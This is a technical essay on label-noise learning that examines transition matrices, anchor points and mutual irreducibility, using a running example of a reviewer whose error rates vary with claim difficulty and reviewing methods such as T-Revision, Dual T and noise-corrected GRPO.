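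When each item has only one label, the labels can't show that the assumption is false, because class-conditional noise fits any set of acceptance rates. A supervisor who never errs would produce the same rates if the share of true claims in each kind equaled that kind's acceptance rate. Wei and colleagues could reject the assumption only because they had official labels to compare with the workers' answers.

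### The average matrix

Even when error rates vary, the supervisor still has an average transition matrix. Under Reading A, 500 of the claims are true, and the reviewer rejects 48 of them, 8 easy and 40 hard. The average error rate is therefore 9.6%, and it is the same for false claims. But no individual claim has a 9.6% chance of error, since the chance is 2% for easy claims and 40% for hard ones. The average also depends on the mix of claims. If half the claims were hard, it would rise to 21% even though the reviewer hadn't changed.

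Suppose that someone measures this average correctly and gives it to the learner. For the easy true claims, the formula then returns

(0.98 − 0.096) / (1 − 0.096 − 0.096) ≈ 1.09

which is an impossible probability of 109%. For the 60% kind, it returns 62%, although these claims are all true. Under Reading B the correct average is 13.6%, and the formula gives a probability of 64% to claims that are all false. So the learner does badly even with a perfectly accurate average.

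Applied to the whole batch, the average matrix still gives the correct share of true claims, which is one half under either reading. Someone who only wants to know how many claims are true could use it, as long as the average comes from a similar mix of claims.

Average error rates can also hide misleading labels on some items. *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* (2026) allows error rates to vary but requires the two rates to add up to less than one for every item. Under Reading B, the average rates add up to 0.27, but the rates for hard claims add up to 1.2, so the reviewer is more likely to accept a hard claim if it is false than if it is true.

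A different single matrix wouldn't solve the problem. Liu and colleagues prove that if two groups of items have different matrices, any one matrix fitted to both has a minimum total error that grows with the difference between the groups. For example, if the groups' error rates are 2% and 40%, a single rate's distances from the two must add up to at least 38 percentage points.

### A separate matrix for each level of difficulty

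One fix is to divide the items by difficulty and estimate a separate matrix for each level. The error rate within a level may then be close to constant. If the learner can recognise the two hard kinds of claim, it can treat them as a separate group.

In the easy group, the estimated error rate is still 2%. In the hard group, the estimator assumes that the kind with the highest acceptance rate is all true and the kind with the lowest is all false. It therefore attributes the 40 rejections in one kind and the 40 acceptances in the other to mistakes, and puts both error rates at 40%. The corrected posteriors are

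(0.60 − 0.40) / 0.20 = 1 and (0.40 − 0.40) / 0.20 = 0

which is Reading A.

The repair returns Reading A even when Reading B is true. Reading B also has a constant error rate for each class within the hard group, but its two rates add up to more than one, which the estimator rules out from the start. If Reading C is true, the repair labels all claims of the 60% kind true, although about 40 of them are false, and makes as many mistakes about the 40% kind.

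Using separate matrices instead of a single matrix doesn't change any of the learner's best guesses in this example. It only raises the learner's confidence about the hard claims from about 60% to 100%. This is an improvement if Reading A is true, but if Reading B is true, the learner gives 200 wrong answers with 100% confidence.

More informative features could rule out Reading C, but the learner would need some other information to choose between Readings A and B. Liu and colleagues show that with two classes and known groups, the supervisor's labels and two suitable features are enough to identify each group's matrix without anchor points. Each feature must carry information about the true class, and the features must be independent of each other within each class. But the result holds only up to swapping the class names, and swapping "true" and "false" within the hard group turns Reading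 A into Reading B.

The learner also needs to know which items are hard. With two classes and two groups, Liu and colleagues' condition requires two suitable features if the learner knows the groups and seven if it doesn't. Zhou and colleagues used the correct answers to sort their problems by difficulty, although they found the same trends with an estimate that didn't require those answers. In the claims example, the learner could treat a kind of claim as hard when its acceptance rate is close to one half. But if Reading C is true, the rate is close to one half because the kind contains both true and false claims, and the reviewer judges them no worse than other claims.

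Dividing the items more finely doesn't solve this problem. If every kind of claim has its own group, the assumption of one matrix per group is automatically true, but the learner again has to work out three unknowns from a single acceptance rate.

### When one rate is close enough

Defenders of the constant matrix can reply that it only needs to be a useful approximation. To see when it is, suppose that the supervisor errs equally often on true and false claims of any one kind. Let *e* be the real error rate for some kind of claim, and let *ē* be the single rate that the learner uses for everything, with *ē* below one half. If the claims of this kind are all true, the supervisor accepts a share 1 − *e* of them, and the formula gives them a probability of

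1 − (*e* − *ē*) / (1 − 2*ē*)

of being true. The fraction is the learner's mistake. With an assumed rate of 10% and a real rate of 15%, the probability comes out at about 94% instead of 100%, which is close enough for many purposes. With 40% and 45%, it drops to 75%. So the error rates must be close together, and the more error-prone the supervisor is overall, the closer they have to be.

The spread matters less for best guesses, because the probability above falls below one half only if *e* is greater than one half, whatever the value of *ē*. A constant matrix therefore gives correct best guesses for these claims unless the supervisor is usually wrong about them. This no longer holds if the supervisor makes one-sided errors, because the majority verdict can be misleading even when the supervisor is right more than half the time on each class.

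The approximation has some practical support. *Noise-corrected GRPO* (El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues, 2025) studied training in which a language model writes several answers to each question and a second model, the reward model, accepts or rejects them. It measured the reward model's two error rates on questions with known answers, half of which had been altered to be wrong. One reward model accepted 2.0% of the wrong answers and rejected 39.2% of the right ones. Correcting for these rates raised a small Llama model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 52.5% to 59.2%. For programming tasks, a different reward model accepted 53% of the wrong programs, and the correction raised the same Llama model's accuracy only from 8.55% to 8.68%.

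But these gains are weak evidence that error rates are roughly constant. In the version of training that produced them, the model learns from how each answer scores relative to the other answers to the same question. Subtracting the same number from every score doesn't change the differences between them, so the correction only multiplies those differences by the same factor, about 1.7 in the mathematics case. This gives the reward more weight against the penalty for drifting away from the original model, but never changes which of two answers scores higher. El Mansouri and colleagues leave error rates that vary with difficulty to future work, and their method relies on checked labels to measure the rates.

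Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested a similar correction on errors that depend on the question. They trained a model on mathematics problems with wrong answer keys taken from the model's own mistakes, after removing the 16.4% that the dataset should not have counted as wrong. With half of the keys wrong, the correction gave no consistent benefit, even though Zhu and Kang supplied the true noise rates. The correction and the four other modified training methods they tried were all 3.1 to 7.3 percentage points less accurate than ordinary training on correct keys.

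An average error rate describes this data poorly, because a wrong answer key penalises the correct answer every time the question comes up. Gupta and Joshi conclude that existing corrections work on class-conditional noise and fail when the errors depend on the question. Wrong keys did less damage when they were rarer. With 10% of the keys wrong, Zhu and Kang's model lost only 1.5 points on average.

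Zhu and Kang found the same problem with human mistakes. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset in which people had translated questions into database queries, and had to correct 372 of them. Models trained on the original examples with the noise correction were 5.1% to 16.3% less accurate than models trained on the corrected examples, and one did significantly worse with the noise correction than without it. They attribute errors in such datasets to ambiguous language and to the way a query depends on the contents of the database. This suggests mistakes are more common on harder questions, but Zhu and Kang didn't measure difficulty.

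## Anchor points: whether they exist, can be found and carry over

A learner who accepts one matrix for all items as an approximation still has to estimate its entries. This is usually done by reading the error rates from anchor points, the items whose features make the true class certain.

### How an anchor point reveals the error rates

Liu and Tao (2014), in *Classification with Noisy Labels by Importance Reweighting*, showed how this works with two classes. They assume that at least one item is certainly true given its features and at least one is certainly false. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* uses the same idea for any number of classes. It calls an item with features *x* an anchor point for class *i* if

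P(true label *i* | features *x*) = 1

and also admits items for which this probability is close to 1.

Written out for a single label *j*, the equation that links the noisy and clean posteriors is

*q*ⱼ(*x*) = Σₖ *T*ₖⱼ *p*ₖ(*x*)

where the sum runs over all the classes *k* that could be the true one. At an anchor point for class *i*, *p*ᵢ is 1 and the other probabilities are 0. Every term but one disappears, leaving *q*ⱼ(*x*) = *T*ᵢⱼ. The supervisor's labels on such items therefore show row *i* of the transition matrix, and one anchor point per class gives the whole matrix. If some claims are certainly true given their features, and the reviewer accepts 98% of them, then the reviewer rejects true claims 2% of the time.

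With two classes, the learner doesn't need to be told which items are anchor points. As the previous section explained, the supervisor accepts false items least often, provided the two error rates add up to less than one. So if some items are certainly false, the lowest acceptance rate equals the rate at which the supervisor accepts false items. Likewise, if some items are certainly true, the lowest rejection rate equals the rate at which the supervisor rejects true items. Without anchor points, these two minimums are only upper limits on the error rates.

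### Anchor points that the supervisor gets wrong

The definition of an anchor point doesn't mention the supervisor, so an input can qualify even if the supervisor usually mislabels it. Under Reading B, where the reviewer is usually wrong about hard claims, the kind of claim that the reviewer accepts 60% of the time is always false. Each such claim is therefore an anchor point for "false". A learner who knew this could estimate the reviewer's 60% error rate from the labels on these claims as accurately as the 2% rate from the easy claims. The 27 tax calculations with wrong answer keys are also anchor points, because the tax rules determine each answer, and the program that wrote the key has an error rate of 100% on them.

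If the features determine the true label, every item is an anchor point, however bad the supervisor is. The method doesn't require items that the supervisor labels without error, and systematic errors may leave none. The claims example has none, because the reviewer makes mistakes even on easy claims.

The method requires that anchor points exist for every class, that the learner can find them using only the supervisor's labels, and that the error rates measured there carry over to the other items. Mistakes on hard items don't affect whether anchor points exist, but they interfere with finding them and with carrying the error rates over.

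### When anchor points exist

Under Readings A and B, all 1,000 claims are anchor points. Under Reading C, the features don't determine whether the 200 hard claims are true, so only the 800 easy claims are anchor points. These are still enough, because the method needs only one kind of item per class.

A class lacks anchor points only if no item certainly belongs to it. This could happen if every photograph of a wolf were so blurred that it might show a dog. Liu and Tao expect this to be rare, because items far from the boundary between two classes probably belong to one of them with near certainty. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* describes the anchor-point condition as quite strong for some real applications. Both can be right, because whether anchor points exist depends on how informative the features are. A learner that sees only a claim's subject and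 length will have fewer anchor points than one that sees the whole claim.

### Why the learner finds only the easiest ones

To look for anchor points, a learner usually trains a neural network to predict the supervisor's labels. For each class, the learner picks the item with the highest predicted probability of that label, and uses the network's predicted probabilities for that item as a row of the transition matrix. *Best Transition Matrix Esitimation or Best Label Noise Robustness Classifier?* (2025) reports that researchers typically use the 97th percentile of these probabilities to choose the items. The paper averages several estimates to get a more accurate matrix.

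*Dual T* (2020) notes that this search has been proven to work for two classes, but that there is no proof for more. A failure with three is easy to construct. Suppose a supervisor writes "wolf" for 40% of wolves and 45% of huskies, and the correct label is still the most common one for each animal. The items most often labelled "wolf" are then huskies, so the learner would use them as anchor points for wolves. De Juan and colleagues exclude such cases by assuming that the supervisor writes each label most often for items that belong to that class.

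When error rates vary with difficulty, the search for anchor points measures the reviewer's lowest error rate instead of a typical one, even with two classes. Among claims that are certainly true, the reviewer's acceptance rate is one minus the error rate, so the claims with the highest acceptance rate are the ones the reviewer is least likely to misjudge. This is why the learner gets 2% for both classes in the claims example. Using the 97th percentile makes no difference here, because the easy true claims make up the top 40% by acceptance rate.

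The learner can't simply add hard anchor points to the sample, because it can't identify them from the labels. A claim that the reviewer accepts 60% of the time could be an anchor point for "true", an anchor point for "false" or neither.

There is also a statistical problem, which would remain if the supervisor had a single error rate. The method depends on estimating a probability accurately at one particular item. De Juan and colleagues note that the error of the best possible estimate shrinks only in proportion to

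*n*^(−*α*/(2*α*+*d*))

where *n* is the number of labels, *d* the number of features and *α* a measure of how smoothly the probability changes between items. With ten features and *α* = 1, the exponent is −1/12, so halving the error takes 4,096 times as many labels. An ordinary average over a fixed group of items would need four times as many.

Overconfident neural networks add to the problem. In *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021) tested several methods on CIFAR-10 after changing 40% of the labels in each class to one other class. They measured how far each row of the estimated transition matrix was from the true row, on a scale from 0 to 100. Assuming that every label is correct would give a distance of 40. The standard search for anchor points gave 39.1, which is only slightly better.

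### Why the error rates do not carry over

Suppose now that the learner has found genuine anchor points and measured the error rates there exactly. If the matrix varies from item to item, the derivation above gives

*q*ⱼ(*x*) = *T*ᵢⱼ(*x*)

as Xia, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Part-dependent Label Noise*, write it. The *x* on the right matters, because the labels reveal the supervisor's error rate on that item and on no other. The AI judge described earlier, which rejected 0.6% of correct solutions to easy problems and 49% of those to hard ones, shows how large the difference can be. The features settle whether each solution is correct, so all of them are anchor points, and a learner who used the easiest would underestimate the error rate on the hardest about eightyfold.

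In the full claims example, this mistake leaves the best guesses correct under Reading A. It does more damage if one class has no easy items. Suppose the 400 easy false claims are gone, which could happen when an AI system is trained on human approval.

Under Reading A, the remaining 600 claims are as follows.

| Number of claims | Truth | Share the reviewer accepts | Probability of being true after correction |
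|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | all true | 98% | 100% |
| 100 | all true | 60% | 34.5% |
| 100 | all false | 40% | 0% |

The lowest acceptance rate is now 40%, so the learner concludes that the reviewer accepts 40% of false claims. The lowest rejection rate is still 2%. For the hard true claims, the formula gives

(0.60 − 0.40) / (1 − 0.02 − 0.40) = 0.20 / 0.58 ≈ 0.345

Without the correction, the learner would have followed the reviewer's majority verdict and been right about all 600 claims. After the correction, it labels 100 true claims as false, and its accuracy falls to 83%.

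Both error rates are correct for the claims they came from, since the reviewer rejects 2% of easy true claims and accepts 40% of hard false ones. The learner's only mistake is applying the 2% rate to hard true claims, of which the reviewer rejects 40%. If the learner had used 40% for both classes, the formula would have given a probability of 1.

The correction changes best guesses here because the two estimated rates differ. The learner labels a claim true if its corrected probability is above one half, which happens when

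*q* > (1 + *e*₋ − *e*₊) / 2

When the two rates are equal, the threshold for the acceptance rate stays at one half, as it was before the correction. When they are 40% and 2%, it rises to 69%, and any true claim that the reviewer accepts less often than that gets the wrong label. A true claim accepted 60% of the time gets the wrong label once the gap between the two rates exceeds 20 percentage points.

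Under Reading B, the correction would help by accident. The learner would now correctly label the 60% kind as false but would still be wrong about the 40% kind, so it would make 100 mistakes instead of 200. The labels can't show which of these situations the learner is in.

### Using the wrong item as an anchor point

Under Reading C, the same batch of 600 claims has no anchor points for "false". The claims with the lowest acceptance rate are 39.6% true, but the learner treats them as certainly false. *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?* gives a general formula for this kind of mistake. Let *L* be a table whose column *i* holds the clean posterior of the item that the learner uses as an anchor point for class *i*. The learner then estimates the matrix as

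*LᵀT*

instead of *T*. (The paper prints *TL*, which is the same formula if the rows and columns of *T* change places.) If every chosen item is a genuine anchor point, *L* has ones on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the estimate is correct. Otherwise, each estimated row is a blend of the true rows.

For the 40% kind, the blend gives an acceptance rate of

0.396 × 0.98 + 0.604 × 0.02 ≈ 0.40

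so the learner again estimates that the reviewer accepts 40% of false claims. Under Reading C, the actual figure is 2%. Under Reading A, 40% is right for these claims but wrong as a figure for false claims in general once the easy ones are put back. A learner who suspects a problem therefore can't tell whether it has chosen a bad anchor point or found a good one among the hard items.

### Better estimates of a single matrix

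Several methods avoid relying on a few extreme items, but most of them still estimate one matrix for everything.

T-Revision, the method proposed in *Are Anchor Points Really Indispensable in Label-Noise Learning?*, starts with the matrix estimated from the most extreme items and adds a table of adjustments, which it learns together with the classifier. During training, it weights each example by the estimated probability that its label is the true class, divided by the estimated probability that the supervisor would write that label. Validation measures how well the result predicts the supervisor's labels on held-out items.

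That check can't settle the claims example, because any pair of error rates between 0 and 2% predicts the reviewer's labels perfectly, but no single matrix with a 40% error rate does. The adjustments are also the same for every item, so they can't raise the error rate for hard claims alone. In the CIFAR-10 test by Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama, the adjustments made almost no difference, and the distance from the true matrix stayed at 39.1.

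*Dual T* reduces the statistical error by estimating in two steps. A network first predicts which label the supervisor will give, and the learner then counts how often the actual label differs from the prediction. Counting labels requires less precision than estimating probabilities. In the same CIFAR-10 test, the distance fell to 19.4. But the method still uses extreme items as anchor points and produces a single matrix.

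#### The smallest shape that contains the labels

Li, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Provably End-to-end Label-noise Learning without Anchor Points*, estimate the transition matrix geometrically instead. With three classes, the probabilities of an item's possible true labels are a point in a triangle whose corners each represent certainty about one label. The transition matrix maps this triangle to a smaller one that contains every noisy posterior. Li and colleagues choose the smallest triangle that contains all the noisy posteriors and read the matrix from its corners. With more classes, they use a higher-dimensional shape.

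The method needs no item exactly at a corner, but the clean posteriors have to be "sufficiently scattered". With three classes, the region they span must contain the circle that just touches all three sides of the triangle. (A further condition excludes rotated triangles that would fit equally well.) In general, for *C* classes, mixtures of the clean posteriors, scaled up or down as needed, must include every vector *v* that satisfies

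*v*₁ + *v*₂ + … ≥ √(*C* − 1) · ‖*v*‖

where ‖*v*‖ is the vector's length. If this holds and the matrix is the same for all items, Li and colleagues prove that unlimited data gives the true matrix. They also assume that the supervisor is more likely to give items of each class the correct label than any particular wrong one.

This helps when anchor points are missing and there are many classes. Li and colleagues removed the 10% of CIFAR-10 images in each class that most clearly belonged to it, then changed 45% of the labels in each class to one other class. T-Revision's accuracy was 79% with those images left in and 54% without them, although its results varied widely between runs. The accuracy of their own method fell from 89% to 84%.

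With two classes, however, there is no improvement. For *C* = 2, squaring both sides of the condition reduces it to *v*₁*v*₂ ≥ 0, so the mixtures must include every vector with no negative entries, which requires anchor points for both classes. In the claims example, the triangle becomes an interval, and the shortest one containing all the acceptance rates runs from 0.02 to 0.98, so the method gives error rates of 2%, as before. Without the easy false claims, the interval runs from 0.40 to 0.98, and the hard true claims again get a probability of 0.345.

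#### The most distinct predictions

Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama use the fact that a transition matrix can't make two items' noisy posteriors further apart than their clean posteriors. Among the explanations that fit the noisy labels, their method therefore selects the one in which the items' predicted clean posteriors are furthest apart, measured by total variation distance averaged over pairs of items.

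The method works without finding the anchor points, but the proof assumes that the sample contains some for every class. It was tested on data where one matrix does apply to all items. With 40% of labels changed, the version that learns the matrix by gradient descent reduced the distance from the true matrix to 1.6. Accuracy rose from 65.5% without correction to 89.8%, compared with 91.9% when the network was trained on correct labels.

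In the claims example, Reading C gives the most distinct predictions that a single matrix allows. Reading A's predictions are more distinct, since it makes every claim certainly true or certainly false, but it requires different error rates for easy and hard claims. Allowing different rates wouldn't solve the problem, because Reading B's predictions are exactly as distinct as Reading A's, and preferring distinct predictions then gives no reason to choose one over the other.

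The gains are also much smaller on real mistakes. On Clothing1M, a set of a million pictures of clothes with naturally occurring label errors, Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama's best accuracy is 71.7%, compared with 69.9% for ordinary training. Li and colleagues report 72.4% for their method. Clothing1M is a different dataset with a different amount of noise, so varying error rates may not fully explain the smaller gains.

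#### Neighbours with the same true class

These methods estimate error rates from the outermost items or the outline of the data. Zhu, Song and Liu (2021), in *Clusterability as an Alternative to Anchor Points When Learning with Noisy Labels*, also use ordinary items. They assume that each item has the same true class as its two nearest neighbours in a network's internal representation, though the learner doesn't need to know which class that is. If the supervisor errs independently on the three items, with the same transition matrix for each, the patterns of agreement among the three labels determine the matrix.

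Because hard items now count too, the learner notices more mistakes. Suppose each claim's two nearest neighbours are of the same kind. By symmetry, the two error rates come out equal, and the share of pairs that the reviewer accepts together is

½ · [(1 − *e*)² + *e*²] = 0.436

which gives *e* ≈ 6.8%. This is above the 2% from the easiest claims but below the 9.6% average under Reading A. Readings B and C would also give 6.8%, because the labels are the same, although the correct averages are 13.6% and 2%. The hard claims of the 60% kind get a probability of about 62%.

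Removing the easy false claims causes the same reversal. The agreement patterns now imply that the reviewer rejects 2.9% of true claims and accepts 46% of false ones, which gives claims of the 60% kind only about a 27% probability of being true.

The assumption about neighbours is easiest to satisfy if the network has learned from correct labels. Zhu, Song and Liu found that, with a network trained this way, an image and its two neighbours had the same true class in 99.99% of cases on CIFAR-10. When 40% of the training labels were wrong, the figure was about 80% on CIFAR-10 and 68% on CIFAR-100. Hard items are probably over-represented among the failures, since an image that looks like another class tends to have neighbours from that class.

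On CIFAR-10 with labels from human workers, the method reached 90.6% accuracy, compared with 83.5% for ordinary training, so a single matrix can be useful even when people make the labeling errors. But Co-teaching, which has two networks choose reliable examples for each other and estimates no matrix, reached 90.4%, so the method's accuracy is weak evidence that its matrix was right for the hard images.

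#### Recent methods

The September 2026 paper by de Juan and colleagues replaces the single anchor point with a set of items. For each class, the learner trains a model to recognise items that the supervisor would give that label. It then selects a set in which that label is as common as possible, subject to a minimum size, and uses the frequencies of all the labels in the set to estimate the matrix. The set may contain some items of other classes. With probability at least 1 − *δ*, the error in any entry is at most

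*C* · (*R* + *ε*) + √(2 ln(*K*/*δ*) / *m*)

Here *R* is the smallest share of items from other classes in any set of the required size, and *ε* measures how far the selected set falls short of the best one. *K* is the number of classes, and *m* is the number of items in the set that the learner uses to count labels. *C* is 2 divided by the difference between the probability that the supervisor writes the label for items of the right class and the highest such probability for items of any wrong class. *C* is about 2.1 for a reviewer who errs 2% of the time and 10 for one who errs 40% of the time, so flaws in the set can matter more when the supervisor is less reliable.

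This deals with missing anchor points and avoids estimating a probability at a single item. The guarantee still assumes one matrix, and with more data it favours a smaller share of the items, because smaller sets can be purer. In the claims example, a minimum size of up to 40% of the claims again gives an estimate of 2%. A minimum of 50% would force the learner to include the 60% kind and raise the estimate to 9.6%, which happens to be the correct average under Reading A but would be wrong under the other readings.

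*Noise-Aware Framework for Correcting Corrupted Labels* (2026) estimates one matrix by training a model on items whose labels seem clean and using its predictions in place of the true labels. If the seemingly clean items are the easy ones, the method relies on the assumption that what the model learns from them also applies to hard items. Even if it does, the estimated matrix is an average and has the problems described in the previous section.

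*Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels* (2025) found that transition-matrix methods also do substantially worse in practice when errors depend on the item than when noise is symmetric. With symmetric noise, the method by Li and colleagues was usually more accurate when it estimated the matrix better. Once more than half of the labels were wrong, its estimates became much worse and its accuracy dropped noticeably.

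### Letting the matrix vary

A more direct response is to give different items different matrices. Xia and colleagues suggest that people judge an object by its parts, so mistakes should depend on the parts too. They describe each item as a weighted mixture of *r* parts, with weights *h*₁(*x*), *h*₂(*x*) and so on that add up to one. Each part has its own matrix *P*ʲ, and an item's matrix is

*T*(*x*) ≈ Σⱼ *h*ⱼ(*x*) *P*ʲ

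with the same weights. The matrices of the parts are constant, and so is the rule for combining them.

The rule can represent difficulty that comes from a claim's individual parts, but not from their combination. If reviewers struggle with statistics, every claim that contains statistics can have a higher error rate. But the rule takes a weighted average of the error rates on the parts, which can't exceed the highest of them. If reviewers err 10% of the time on each of two parts, the rule can't give an error rate of 40% for a claim that is hard only because it combines them.

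The method also needs at least *r* anchor points per class. If nobody supplies them, the learner picks them from the noisy data in the usual way and gets easy items. Parts that occur mainly in hard items will barely appear in these anchor points, so the learner has little evidence about the matrices for those parts, which are the ones it needs most. Xia and colleagues add the adjustments from T-Revision to compensate for badly chosen anchor points.

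Xia and colleagues report that, with half the labels wrong, their method beat earlier ones by almost 10 percentage points on CIFAR-10. The artificial errors were instance-dependent but did not follow difficulty. The researchers drew each image's error rate at random around a chosen average and used the image's features only to decide which wrong label was likely, so an easy image was as likely to get a high error rate as a hard one. The experiment shows that the method can cope with some variation between images, but it doesn't test the case in which the easiest images have unusually low error rates.

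Zhu, Song and Liu also have a local version of their method, which estimates a separate matrix for each neighbourhood of similar items and requires the matrix to be constant within that neighbourhood. They tested it on artificial noise generated in much the same way. With 60% of CIFAR-10 labels wrong, 300 local matrices gave an accuracy of 77.4%, compared with 70.7% for a single matrix. On CIFAR-100, local matrices lowered accuracy from 53.0% to 49.8%. A matrix for 100 classes has 10,000 entries, and each neighbourhood had only 10,000 images to estimate them from.

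A neighbourhood can also be too small if it contains only one kind of claim, which leaves the error rate undetermined, or only the two hard kinds, which leads the learner to Reading A whichever reading is true. The same problems arise with separate matrices for each level of difficulty.

Ren (2026), in *MIND*, studies labels produced by AI models, whose mistakes tend to cluster on particular kinds of input, such as thin objects or surfaces without texture in three-dimensional scans. The method uses a small number of matrices, one for each type of error, and blends them according to the item's features. It assumes that each type of error has some items that belong to it alone, and that the correct label is the dominant one in each matrix, but it doesn't need anchor points for the true classes.

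Ren states a theorem that these conditions, with invertible matrices, determine all the matrices and the blending weights. As stated, the theorem can't be right. A counterexample is the case with a single type of error and the earlier two kinds of item, which have acceptance rates of 70% and 30%. A supervisor who never errs and one who errs 30% of the time on everything would produce the same labels, and both matrices satisfy the conditions. Knowing which items share a matrix doesn't determine the matrix, so the learner still needs anchor points for the true classes or a substitute for them.

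In practice, Ren's method fills in the matrices by comparing the supervisor's labels with the predictions of the model being trained. This works to the extent that the model is right where the supervisor is wrong. If the model has learned the supervisor's mistakes on thin objects, the two agree there and the method records a low error rate. Ren reports better results than earlier methods on scans labelled by networks that were wrong about 20% to 40% of the time, so the model evidently doesn't copy all the mistakes.

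In other recent work, Feng and colleagues let the matrix vary freely but limit how bad the supervisor can be by assuming that the correct label dominates in every item's matrix. This assumption rules out Reading B, as does the limit on each item's error rates in *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise*.

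## Irreducibility: how far the two classes may overlap

Mutual irreducibility, the third assumption, limits how much the distributions of true and false claims may overlap. It is weaker than requiring anchor points but still leaves only one explanation of the supervisor's labels, provided each class has a single error rate. *Classification with Asymmetric Label Noise* (Blanchard, Flaska and colleagues, 2016) works out the theory for two classes.

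### The contamination model

The reviewer's decisions sort the claims into an accepted pile and a rejected pile, each containing some claims that belong in the other. Let *P*₊ be the distribution of features among true claims and *P*₋ the distribution among false ones. Let *Q*₊ and *Q*₋ be the distributions in the accepted and rejected piles, which the learner can observe. The contamination model states that

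*Q*₊ = (1 − *c*₊) · *P*₊ + *c*₊ · *P*₋

*Q*₋ = (1 − *c*₋) · *P*₋ + *c*₋ · *P*₊

where *c*₊ is the share of accepted claims that are false and *c*₋ is the share of rejected claims that are true. These contamination rates differ from the error rates used so far, which are shares of the true or false claims. Liu and colleagues prove that, with two classes and one transition matrix for all items, identifying either pair of rates is equivalent to identifying the other.

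Blanchard and colleagues had a problem from nuclear physics in mind. Detectors that count neutrons also pick up gamma rays, so physicists can't collect a pure sample of either. A gamma ray that ends up in the neutron sample is not especially likely to be unusual, so the model treats the gamma rays in that sample as a random draw from all gamma rays. Applied to a reviewer, the same model assumes that the false claims the reviewer accepts are a random draw from all false claims.

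### How much of one distribution fits inside another

The maximal proportion of a distribution *H* in a distribution *F*, written κ(*F* | *H*), is the largest share α for which

*F* = α · *H* + (1 − α) · *G*

for some distribution *G*. Since *G* can't contain a negative amount of anything, α can't exceed the ratio of *F* to *H* for any kind of item that occurs in *H*. The maximal proportion is therefore the smallest of these ratios:

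κ(*F* | *H*) = min *f*(*x*) / *h*(*x*)

where *f* and *h* are the two densities. (With infinitely many possible items, the ratio may only approach this minimum.)

In the claims example, both piles contain 500 claims, so each ratio is just one count divided by the other. The ratios are 392/8 = 49 for the first kind of claim, 8/392 ≈ 0.0204 for the second, 60/40 = 1.5 for the third and 40/60 ≈ 0.67 for the fourth. The smallest is 0.0204, so the rejected distribution can make up at most about 2% of the accepted one.

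*F* is irreducible with respect to *H* if κ(*F* | *H*) = 0, which means that *F* cannot be written as a mixture containing a positive proportion of *H*. The classes are mutually irreducible if κ(*P*₊ | *P*₋) and κ(*P*₋ | *P*₊) are both zero. Blanchard and colleagues show that this holds exactly when the clean posterior reaches, or comes arbitrarily close to, both 0 and 1.

### Why only one solution is left

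The learner sees the two piles but not the clean distributions. Blanchard and colleagues get round this by rewriting the first equation so that it no longer contains *P*₋:

*Q*₊ = (1 − *k*₊) · *P*₊ + *k*₊ · *Q*₋, with *k*₊ = *c*₊ / (1 − *c*₋)

The accepted pile is now a mixture of true claims and a share *k*₊ of the rejected pile. If *P*₊ contained some of *P*₋, the learner couldn't tell how much of the overlap between the piles came from the reviewer's mistakes and how much from the claims themselves. Irreducibility excludes the second source, so *k*₊ must equal the maximal proportion κ(*Q*₊ | *Q*₋), which the learner can compute. The same argument gives *k*₋, and the contamination rates follow:

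*c*₊ = *k*₊(1 − *k*₋) / (1 − *k*₊*k*₋) and *c*₋ = *k*₋(1 − *k*₊) / (1 − *k*₊*k*₋)

The argument also needs *c*₊ + *c*₋ to be less than 1, which excludes the mirror-image solution. Roughly, this means that most labels are right on average, although the examples given one label can be mostly mislabeled if those given the other are clean enough.

In the claims example, *k*₊ and *k*₋ are both 0.0204, so both contamination rates come out at 2%. To recover the true claims, the learner subtracts 0.0204 times the rejected pile from the accepted pile, which removes all 8 accepted claims of the second kind. The remainder, scaled back up to 500 claims, contains 400 of the first kind, none of the second, 60.4 of the third and 39.6 of the fourth. This is Reading C, which the anchor-point method also returned.

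The method can work well when the model is right. Blanchard and colleagues mixed two classes of artificial waveforms so that 10% of one sample and 25% of the other came from the wrong class, and the method estimated 9.8% and 27.9%. For handwritten 3s and 8s with the same contamination, it estimated 13.3% and 25.7%. An alternative that used the lowest and highest predicted probabilities was less reliable. It estimated the 25% contamination in the digits as 5.6%, although they note that other researchers had more success with it. Since they set the contamination rates without regard to difficulty, these tests don't show how well the method works when the errors are on hard items.

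### What anchor points add

With a finite number of kinds of item, as in the claims example, irreducibility and the anchor-point condition are the same, because the smallest ratio can be zero only if some kind of claim occurs in one class and never in the other.

Irreducibility can hold without anchor points when a feature can take any value. Suppose the learner sees only a numerical score for each claim, and the scores follow bell curves of equal width, centred higher for true claims than for false ones. However high its score, a claim might still be false, so there are no anchor points in the strict sense. But the probability that it is true approaches 1 as the score rises, and the classes are mutually irreducible.

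If the two curves differ in width, irreducibility fails in one direction. The violation can be serious when the classes are close together, but it becomes negligible when they are well separated. For example, if the curve for true claims is twice as wide as the one for false claims, the false distribution can make up 42% of the true one when their centres are one standard deviation of the narrower curve apart. The share falls to 11% at three standard deviations and 0.1% at six.

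The stronger condition makes estimation faster. Irreducibility alone guarantees that the estimate eventually becomes correct, but Blanchard and colleagues note that no estimator can guarantee a fixed speed for all distributions. The items needed to get the estimate right may be arbitrarily rare. Ramaswamy, Scott and Tewari (2016), in *Mixture Proportion Estimation via Kernel Embedding of Distributions*, define an "anchor set" as a set of items that has at least some fixed probability in one class and lies outside the range of the other. With such a set, the error of a suitable estimator is roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of items.

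### Errors on hard claims break the mixture equations

Under Readings A and B, the features determine whether each claim is true, so the two classes don't overlap and are mutually irreducible however many mistakes the reviewer makes. They are also mutually irreducible under Reading C, because one easy kind of claim is always true and the other is always false. The learner therefore can't use irreducibility to choose between the three readings.

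The assumption that fails under Readings A and B is the contamination model. Under Reading A, 100 of the 500 true claims (20%) are hard. If the reviewer's mistakes were a random draw, about 10 of the 48 wrongly rejected true claims would be hard, but 40 (83%) are. Similarly, if a blurry X-ray is more likely to get a wrong label than a clear one, as *Model-agnostic information transfer and fusion for classification with label noise* says, the mislabelled scans would be blurrier than the rest.

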